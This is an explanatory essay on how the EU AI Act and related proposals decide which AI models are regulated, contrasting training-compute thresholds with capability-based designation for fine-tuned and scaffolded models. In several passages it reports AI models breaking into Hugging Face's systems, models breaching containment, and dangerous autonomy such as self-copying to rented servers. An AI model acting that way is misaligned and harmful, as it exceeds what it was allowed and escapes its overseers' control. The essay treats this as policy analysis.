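# Capability tests as a regulatory trigger for modified and scaffolded AI models

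## How AI rules decide which models they cover, and which modified models they miss

Most rules for advanced AI models apply to a model once its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a fixed level, called a *compute threshold*. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP; multiplying 2.5 by 1.3 takes one. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and developers whose models pass it take on the Act's heaviest duties.

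A model can become more capable after its original training, when other companies, researchers or hobbyists retrain it or connect it to software that lets it act on a computer instead of only answering questions. Both steps take far less computing power than the original training. Some people therefore propose *capability-based designation*, which would also let regulators cover a model because of what tests show it can do, whatever its training compute. Opponents doubt that test results are consistent enough to decide who a law applies to.

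Some arithmetic gives a sense of the numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip. At its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 would keep roughly a thousand such chips busy for a year, and in practice longer, since chips rarely run at full speed. A developer can also work from the model's design. For the usual kind of large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

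C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also known as its weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of text comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general chatbot on discharge letters so that it drafts them in the right form. The term also covers training on another model's outputs and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt guides changes to its weights. A *scaffold* is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts without changing its weights. For example, a scaffold might let the model run commands in a terminal, store its notes and show it the error message when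 its code fails. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. A user who has a model try a programming problem a hundred times and keeps the answer that works uses a hundred times the inference compute of a single try.

An *open-weight model*, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A *derivative* is a model made by modifying another model's weights. If a law firm fine-tunes a copy of Llama on contracts, the result is a derivative, Meta is the original developer and the law firm is the modifier. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance on a test. For example, a tester who gets a poor result from a bare question might rewrite the instructions, give the model a terminal and allow ten attempts before recording what it can do.

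### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers would like to sort models by the harm they could do, but that is hard to measure early, so they use training compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for this choice. Training compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, by which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with greater skill. Developers can also estimate the total before training begins, because they have to plan for their chips, so a regulator can ask for precautions before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works.

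A high training-compute threshold also has the practical advantage of sparing small companies and falling on rich ones, because computing power costs money. It is fairly hard to game too, since a developer who trims training compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter. Exceeding the compute threshold would trigger notification and closer examination, and the results would help decide which safeguards a developer needs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later study for the Commission's research service that Heim co-wrote, is more guarded about the proxy. It reports that the link between capability and the compute used in pre-training (the large first stage of training) has weakened. Models now improve by reasoning for longer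 when people use them and by training on data that other models generate. Developers also update their models so often that it has become hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Erben, Negele and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before deployment, and recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite requests from experts and EU governments. That criticism is about covering too many models, but modified models raise the opposite worry, that the threshold misses some it should cover.

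### The European rule and the one-third test

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission places a model in the lower tier if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's *provider* is usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

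The upper tier consists of *systemic-risk models*. Article 51 of the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, and may argue in that notification that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests to developers were made on 24 August. In the United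 States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" in the guidelines for such a change is that the training compute used for the modification was "greater than a third" of what the original developer used.

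The Commission deliberately made the threshold relative. Under the formula above, fine-tuning a large model takes more operations than fine-tuning a small one on the same amount of text, so a fixed threshold would have treated the two unequally. If the modifier trains all the weights, P is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels. The one-third test then depends only on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

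The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use enough compute to meet its criterion for treating the modifier as a provider, and it describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and that the largest case they knew of among big models took about 14%. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission presents the high threshold as a benefit because it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

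If the original developer has not disclosed the original model's training compute and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. A modifier who passes the threshold on a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model, with all the duties that apply to such models. For other general-purpose models, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as describing the new training data.

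The rules on which computation to count matter as much as the threshold. To decide whether a model belongs in the upper tier, a developer adds up the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning, training any existing weights it started from, and generating any private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It may leave out the computation used for testing and for generating publicly available data. When it trains one model on another's outputs, it may also leave out the computation used to train the other model. A firm can therefore give a small model some of a much stronger model's skill by fine-tuning it on the stronger model's answers, without counting the operations that created that skill.

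### A modification that no threshold catches

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the figure. A start-up downloads the weights, spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning with long software tasks, and puts the result in a scaffold with a terminal, a web browser and a file for notes. The fine-tuning uses about 6% of the original training compute, far less than one third (2.7 × 10^24 FLOP). Total training compute is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below 10^25. The scaffold changes no weights and adds nothing to the count. The inference compute that customers later use to run the agent isn't counted either, even if it runs for days.

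No compute rule therefore applies to the start-up, whatever its agent can do. The original developer must have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, as well as documentation unless its licence qualifies for the open-source exemption. It does not have to assess systemic risk, because its model never entered the upper tier. Unless the Commission intervenes, nobody in the chain has to find out what the agent can do.

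The outcome depends heavily on the base model. Here is the same fine-tuning run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in four settings:

| Training compute of the base model | Size of the modification | Total | Position of the modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24, published | 6% | 8.5 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| 8 × 10^24, but the modifier cannot know or estimate it | Above the substitute line of 3.3 × 10^22 | Unknown to the modifier | Provider, with lower-tier duties for the modification only |
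| 9.8 × 10^24, published | 5% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Not a provider, although the total passes 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^25, published | 2.5% | 2.05 × 10^25 | Not a provider; the original developer keeps its upper-tier duties |

The second row is odd because a modifier who knows less about the base model faces a stricter threshold. This should be rare with open-weight models, whose parameter count is visible and whose developers often publish the number of training tokens. The third row is more awkward. If the original developer had done this fine-tuning, the guidelines would have treated it as a further stage in the life of the same model, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission. An outsider who does the same work is subject to the one-third test instead and falls below its threshold. In the fourth row, someone is at least still responsible for assessing systemic risk. The Commission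 justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will affect the risk, which suggests that it expects developers to foresee the effect of smaller ones.

The rules are less mechanical than they look in the table. The guidelines do not bind the courts, the one-third figure is only an indicator, and the Commission reserves the right to judge each case on its facts. It could decide that a 6% modification had changed a model's capabilities significantly and treat the start-up as a provider. If the base model were in the lower tier, that finding alone would require the start-up to complete paperwork about its modification, but not to test for danger.

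### Autonomy and skill at AI research

For modified models, the most important proposals for capability-based designation concern two capabilities. *Dangerous autonomy* is a model's ability to carry out long, consequential tasks, such as acquiring resources or copying itself to another computer, without human help. *AI-research skill* is its ability to do the engineering and experiments that improve AI models.

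Both skills can improve after the original training. A model that only returns text can describe how to rent a server, but with a terminal, a payment account and a memory, it may be able to rent one. Fine-tuning on long tasks can teach it to notice that a step has failed and try another way. Agent training and tools can help with AI research for similar reasons, since a researcher writes training code, runs it, reads the result and changes something. A model that can do AI research could speed up the making of stronger models, so a regulator that overlooks one such model may soon have several more to deal with.

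An example of the first of these dangers came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report gave the broadest confirmed role to a research model that the company used only internally. The break-in is evidence of what autonomy can lead to, but because it involved a leading laboratory's models, it provides little evidence about whether a modified model below the threshold could do the same.

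The EU's enforcers have taken up both capabilities. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that independent experts helped draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance of a model breaching containment, and that the panel has begun to plan its own work on loss of control. On 16 November, a week before that meeting, the Commission's AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on the automation of AI research and development, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

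## The case for designating models by what tests show they can do

Supporters of capability-based designation point out that a model able to copy itself to a rented server is equally dangerous whether it was trained with 10^24 operations or 10^26. The harm comes from what the model can do, so a law based only on training operations may regulate a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California used a version of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of models above a compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends such thresholds, quotes his veto message. A key question for Newsom was whether to regulate by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The bill also used compute to classify modified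 models. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a separate covered model, while fine-tuning it with less would have produced a "covered model derivative". That threshold is sixty times the computation that the start-up in the earlier example used for its agent.

The preamble to the EU AI Act supports part of this argument. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. It also says that people might better understand a model's full range of capabilities after its release, once other firms have used it.

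Compute predicts capability less well for modified models than for original ones. Pre-training accounts for most of an original model's compute and much of its skill, so the two tend to rise together. Modifiers add skill by other means, such as training the model on well-chosen tasks or on a stronger model's answers, which take comparatively little compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways capability now grows outside the original training run. Users can let a model reason for longer or try repeatedly, they can put it in a scaffold, and developers can compress a large model's skill into a small one that runs on consumer hardware. None of the threshold regimes Ansari reviewed, in the EU, the United States and Britain, attaches any duty to inference compute.

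In Ansari's example, a skill that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. This hundredfold gap is illustrative, and the real gap will vary by task.

Better training methods also weaken a fixed compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a skill that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10^23 in three years, a sixteenth as much. A fixed threshold would then miss new models with that skill, even unmodified ones.

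### How the European Union can designate a model

Article 51 of the AI Act provides two routes into the upper tier. Under point (a), a model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The criterion is still capability, so on a plain reading, a developer whose model matches the world's best with less compute must also notify the Commission. But the article sets no test score by which the developer could determine whether its model qualifies.

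Point (b) is the route for capability-based designation. It allows the Commission to put a model in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission must consider a list of criteria, which Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* reproduces from the Act. Here is how they might apply to the start-up's agent, which combines an open-weight base model, a modest amount of reinforcement learning and a scaffold:

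| Criterion in Annex XIII | The start-up's agent |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Same as the base model |
| Quality or size of the training data | The base model's data plus a small set of software tasks |
| Training compute, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use | 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Same as the base model |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools | Possibly far above the base model |
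| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | None on launch day |
| Number of registered end-users | None on launch day |

Only the row on benchmarks and evaluations would show much of what the start-up has changed. That could be enough for the Commission to designate the model, even if nobody has bought it yet, because the annex doesn't weight the criteria and Article 51 requires equivalent capabilities *or* impact.

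The annex lists autonomy but not AI-research skill, though a test of that skill would count as an evaluation of capabilities. The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so it could add AI-research skill without putting the AI Act through the full legislative process again.

The word "equivalent" is a bigger obstacle. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a stronger model appears. A derivative could do autonomous work well enough to cause serious damage and still be well behind the newest models. The Commission would struggle to fit it under point (b) unless it had a comparable impact through its reach. Supporters who want designation to depend on how dangerous a model is would need an absolute standard instead. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), coordinated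 six expert reports on classifying models, including how to decide when one might pose systemic risk.

The Commission can open a case itself or respond to a *qualified alert* from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and name a contact point for the model's provider, which could be difficult to find if an anonymous hobbyist uploaded the derivative.

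*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but issuing one takes a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 of 60 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to pursue or close it. If it pursues the alert, it can request documents, test the model or ask the provider to take corrective measures. If the panel needs documents from a company before it can decide, a third of its members must authorise the request, and the AI Office may refuse to pass it on.

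After an alert, a model enters the upper tier only if the Commission separately decides to put it there. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure, and the article sets no deadline for the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The upper-tier duties fall on a model's provider, and a start-up that adds 6% to the original training compute does not normally become one. To impose those duties on the start-up behind the agent, the Commission would first have to find that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the model's capabilities, which its guidelines allow, and then that the resulting model was equivalent to the most advanced ones. The same test results might support both findings, but they are separate questions under the guidelines and the Act.

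Once a model is designated, its provider falls under Article 55, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The start-up would then have all the upper-tier duties. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Some duties suit a published model poorly, since there is little point in guarding weights that anyone can download. But having to look for danger would be a real change for a company that previously had no obligation to test.

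A provider who disagrees can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission designated the start-up's model on 1 March, the start-up could apply on 1 September with fresh test results, but a better argument about the old results would not be enough. If the Commission refused, the start-up would have to wait another six months before applying again. Developers replace their models so often that a mistaken designation could last for most of a model's commercial life.

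### Alerts and designations up to December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public record of a qualified alert, or of the Commission designating a model under point (b). An alert could in principle stay confidential, but a designation would be harder to miss because the Commission must publish a list that would include the model.

The panel had not had long to act. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts until its own full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten of the twelve months before August 2026.

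Since then the panel has concentrated on the largest developers. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The agenda also covered *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and how well people can monitor models. The panel then helped with the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission mentions no alert in its account of the panel's 23 November meeting.

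These cases do not test the power to designate small models, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their leading models with far more than 10^25 FLOP and the compute presumption already covers them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation had raised a different legal question, whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The designation procedure has not been tried on a modified model below the threshold, and nobody knows how much evidence the Commission would demand or how long it would take.

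The European Commission would at least not have to argue that loss of control counts as a systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) already gives problems of control over autonomous models as an example of systemic risk, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers in the upper tier must address.

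### Adding tests to compute, or replacing it

Newsom's words could support two different laws. One would abolish the compute threshold and require every model to be judged by its test results. The other would keep the threshold but let a regulator cover models below it when there is evidence of danger. Ansari finds that researchers who criticise thresholds are converging on the view that compute is useful for initial screening but not sufficient on its own. Watson, one of the researchers Ansari discusses, would go further and weigh several drivers of capability together.

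The main objection to abolishing the threshold is cost. Transformer points out that without some filter, a regulator would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. Many start-ups could not afford these evaluations, though large companies could. Other filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to capability, and many can be measured only after release.

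Transformer therefore recommends testing every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, with the government restricting only those with worrying results. In 2024, it suggested setting the threshold just above the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and testing for biological and cyber risks and for self-replication. If the next generation of models turned out to be safe, the government could raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler likewise use compute to decide which models to test and the results to decide which to restrict.

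This design depends on dangerous skills appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. That assumption is reasonable if the aim is to learn when a skill first exists, but it helps much less once the skill has spread. Suppose tests in one year show that the largest models can copy themselves between servers. Two years later, a modifier might produce an open-weight derivative that can do the same with a tenth of the training compute. The first stage would miss the derivative, even though regulators would already know what to test for. Transformer acknowledges that dangerous capabilities will probably reach smaller models but explicitly sets that problem aside, so its case for thresholds is not an argument against designating derivatives as well.

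In the combined design, a compute threshold identifies the models that everyone should expect to be tested, and test results determine which duties apply to them. Designation lets the regulator add a model that the threshold missed.

The EU's rules follow this design only in part. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP brings its provider all the upper-tier duties at once, before any test. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument. Test results influence what the provider must then do, because it must reduce the risks it finds, but they rarely determine whether it has duties at all. The Act relies on capability evidence most heavily under point (b), which the Commission has not yet publicly used.

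The combined design also has a practical gap. The regulator needs evidence to designate a model, but someone has to suspect the model before anyone will pay to test it. A modifier below the threshold has no duty to run the tests or report the results. The Commission has opened some channels that could raise suspicion. People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and firms that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider. Published benchmark scores could also raise suspicion, especially if a small model's results suddenly approached those of the best models.

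Even for large models, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Uuk reports that three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders about this in November, asking the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and evaluation results. The EU would need that capacity even more for designation, because the modifiers that designation is meant to catch may have disclosed nothing.

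Counting more kinds of compute could reduce the number of missed models. Transformer suggests including reinforcement learning or even inference compute, or covering any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. It calls the capability-based option "a bit of a fudge". Counting inference compute is difficult because the modifier cannot know on release day how long customers will run the agent.

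### Counting a scaffold's skill as the model's

The upper tier covers only models, and a scaffold is ordinary software. The AI Act has separate rules for finished AI systems, but these depend largely on what people use the system for, such as ranking job applicants. An agent that is good at renting servers and moving files between them may fall outside those rules. The Commission could regulate it indirectly by having testers run the model in the best scaffold available and treating the result as a capability of the model.

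Suppose the start-up's fine-tuned model completes 15% of a set of day-long software tasks with only a terminal, 30% in a popular open-source scaffold, and 45% in the best scaffold the testers can find. The testers would record 45% as the model's score. Anyone who downloads the weights can download that scaffold too, so 45% fairly describes the capability the start-up released, while the lower scores show only what happens when a user makes less effort.

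Annex XIII gives this approach some legal support because it directs the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". A model has no tools until someone connects them, so the Commission can hardly apply the criterion without examining the model in some kind of scaffold. This is an inference from the text, and no published designation yet shows whether the Commission agrees.

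The approach has some odd results because a model's score can rise without any change to its weights. If a researcher publishes a better scaffold in June, a model that fell short of designation in January may qualify. If a scaffold gives dangerous autonomy to an unmodified open-weight model, the duties fall on the original developer, who may never have heard of the scaffold and cannot recall the weights. The firm that built the scaffold does not become the provider of a model, because it has changed no weights.

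Private scaffolds are harder to account for. If the start-up had a private scaffold in which the model completed 70% of the tasks, testers using public tools would still record 45% and might close the case. They could ask to see the private scaffold only if they knew it existed. Some agents also divide their work among several models, none of which would do well enough alone to justify designation. The budget matters too, because a customer may run an agent for a week on a problem that the testers gave it an hour to solve.

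Gaps like these have led some experts to look beyond models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent scientists set up by the United Nations General Assembly, examined the Hugging Face break-in. It concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the challenge for governance is moving from AI models to AI agents. Panel member Qinghua Lu called for "system-level assurance" that covers both the AI and the system around it.

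Supervising agents directly would catch a private scaffold if the agent ran on a commercial provider's servers, where the provider can monitor use and cut off access. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But most of that evidence comes from large providers, and Ansari warns that controls on their platforms are less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. A modifier can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards built into the model. Supervising agents therefore leaves much of the same gap as a compute threshold when someone downloads a derivative and runs it privately.

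## The case for keeping capability tests out of the trigger

Many critics of capability-based designation favour testing but object to letting a test result decide whether a law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They think regulation should help settle those questions, which it can't do if it applies only after someone has shown that a model is dangerous.

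Opponents of a capability trigger also worry that it would discourage testing. If a worrying result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test, and the public relies on the largest developers for much of what it knows about their models. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, because a regulator or a university can download the weights and run the test itself, and larger when a firm sells access to a fine-tuned model but keeps the weights private.

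Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a trigger based on dangerous properties might work once models clearly show them. They wrote this in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Anyone who rejects a capability trigger still needs another way to deal with the start-up in the earlier example, whose fine-tuned agent falls outside every compute rule. Some opponents would count computation differently, while others would put the duties on the original developer or on any company that spends enough on AI.

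### Repairing the compute count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) keeps the compute threshold but adjusts it for four techniques that add capability with little training compute. An order of magnitude in the last row means a factor of ten.

| Technique | Proposed adjustment | Effect under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | Threshold stays at 10^25 |
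| Building a model from another model | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold | Threshold falls to 10^24 |
| Model expansion | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% | Threshold falls to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 on the cautious estimate |
| Extra inference compute | Treat 2 to 3 extra orders of magnitude as about 2 of training compute | The model's count rises about a hundredfold |

They proposed the fine-tuning rule for the United States, whose reporting threshold was then still in force, because the EU's count already includes fine-tuning. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, so they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. For this they used the scaling law from the 2022 Chinchilla study. A model's prediction error varied by about 1% through chance alone, so they required a fall of 2% to be 95% sure of a real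 improvement. On their reading of the scaling law, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute. The increase is 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

This calculation assumes more general training, but modifiers usually train on a narrow set of tasks to improve one skill. A model's average prediction error may hardly change while it becomes much better at repairing its own code. The paper itself plots three families of models fine-tuned with less than 10% of the base model's compute, and concludes that fine-tuning can significantly affect performance on narrow tasks. It also cites a method that greatly improved test results with between 0.1% and 1%. The 15% rule is therefore a reasonable way to detect that someone has in effect trained a new general model, but a poor way to detect a model that has become dangerous at one narrow skill.

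Pistillo and Villalobos accept this partly for practical reasons. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, far too many for a regulator to track. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million, so fine-tuning it beyond the 15% threshold would cost over $15 million, which only large organisations could afford.

The tenfold figure comes from experiments in which one model learns from another. In *distillation*, a small model trains on a larger model's outputs. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. In *kickstarting*, a trained agent helps train a new one, and in one study the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. *Reincarnation* reuses earlier agents in reinforcement learning. It cut compute by a factor of 10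 to 15 when the goal was to match the old agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it.

Other results are far from tenfold. The best distilled models in one experiment needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, while in another case, developers used a fiftieth of the compute. Some of the figures compare model sizes instead of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest the simpler rule of covering any model whose "teacher" passed the threshold. That would reverse the Commission's current approach, which lets developers exclude the teacher's training compute.

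Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. The 20% to 76% range covers several published methods. The top figure comes from an image model, and the savings for language models reach about 60%. All of these models were small by today's standards.

The inference figure comes from a 2023 analysis that Villalobos co-wrote. On most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request could replace about 100 times the training compute, after which the gains levelled off. The gains continued in mathematics and coding, where 5 to 6 extra orders of magnitude per request could replace 3 or 4 of training compute. Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and normally uses 10^11 per request. If its developer raises that to 10^14, or 1,000 times as much, the regulator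 would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 to train. The paper's own example raises the figure to 10^15, which is an increase of four orders of magnitude, not three as the paper states.

### The repaired count and the start-up's agent

The start-up's fine-tuning used only about 6% of its base model's training compute, which is too little to count under the 15% rule. Even if it did count, the total would be below 10^25.

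The adjustment for building on another model could give the opposite result. If the start-up trained its agent on a stronger model's answers, the threshold would fall to 10^24 and the agent would be well above it. A hobbyist's copy of the same base model would also exceed the threshold after an afternoon of training on a thousand chatbot answers. The lower threshold is based on the assumption that the developer has saved nine-tenths of the computation, but the hobbyist has gained almost nothing. Regulators would have to decide how much training on another model's answers turns fine-tuning into model reuse, and their decision would determine whether thousands of derivatives were covered.

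Pistillo and Villalobos consider a threshold of 10^24 FLOP manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above it by the end of 2024. That count excludes people who download such a model and modify it. They acknowledge that modification techniques are cheap and that the number of developers could grow. Small teams can use these techniques, as Orca's team of six did.

They leave scaffolding for later research, although their inference adjustment would capture part of it. If a customer has the start-up's agent attempt each task a thousand times, inference compute rises by three orders of magnitude, which would push the model's count far above 10^25 FLOP. The same adjustment would also put hundreds of models trained with just over 10^23 FLOP above that level. The adjustment also accounts poorly for tools. A model that can read an error message may fix its program on the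 second attempt, where a model without that tool would fail a hundred times, so the better scaffold uses less computation.

The case for repairing the count is that developers can work out most of it from their own records, without waiting for test results. But the conversion rates are themselves summaries of old capability tests. A "tenfold saving" means that in certain past experiments, a model scored as well as another that had used ten times the compute. A regulator who applies that figure is still relying on test scores, but from other models and possibly several years old. Pistillo and Villalobos note that most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings at all. A rough average may still be good enough for a large developer close to the threshold. For modifications that take little compute, the adjustments tend either to miss the model or to cover nearly every model like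 it.

### Putting the duty on the original developer

A law could make the original developer anticipate what modifiers will do, instead of counting each modifier's computation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) favours this partly because there are so many modifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Rules for all such firms would be hard to enforce and would burden small ones most. Many modifiers also know too little about the base model to judge how they have changed its risks.

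Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance. When lawmakers regulate original developers, they should require developers to work out which modifications could make a model unacceptably dangerous and to guard against them where possible. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate a small group of modifiers if the earlier measures prove insufficient.

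To meet such a duty, a developer that keeps its weights private can vet the customers who want to fine-tune its model, limit how much fine-tuning they do, monitor the results and cut off access. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures are impractical for open models. Someone who has downloaded the weights needs no further permission, so the developer's main opportunity to act is before release, when it can test the model, leave a safety margin or decide not to publish.

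For the later stage, they sketch a rule for modifiers themselves. It would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model and who either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or have other reasons to think the risk is now unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, the model's much greater skill at tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of computing power. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

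The start-up would escape this rule because its base model is below the threshold. Williams and colleagues chose that limit deliberately, to strengthen existing regulation without extending it to new families of models. But they say a less advanced model could in theory become unacceptably dangerous if someone improved it enough, and designation is meant for that case. Their rule also depends partly on capability, since only a test can show "much greater skill".

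Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would have the original developer test the base model under general conditions and the modifier test the new version for its intended purpose. Because the base model still exists, investigators could run both versions to see whose work had caused a problem. Hacker and Holweg would decide whether a modification is substantial by combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change adds or increases risk. Testing for an intended purpose works well for a hospital chatbot but is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, whose purpose is whatever the customer asks for.

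The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out some of the AI Act's duties in more detail, offers little help with the start-up. This is because neither the start-up nor the developer of its base model has upper-tier duties, and adding tools or inference compute would not in itself change that.

### Testing the worst modification before release

Before publishing a model's weights, an original developer can modify the model as a hostile actor would, rather than only predict what modifiers might achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning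 methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

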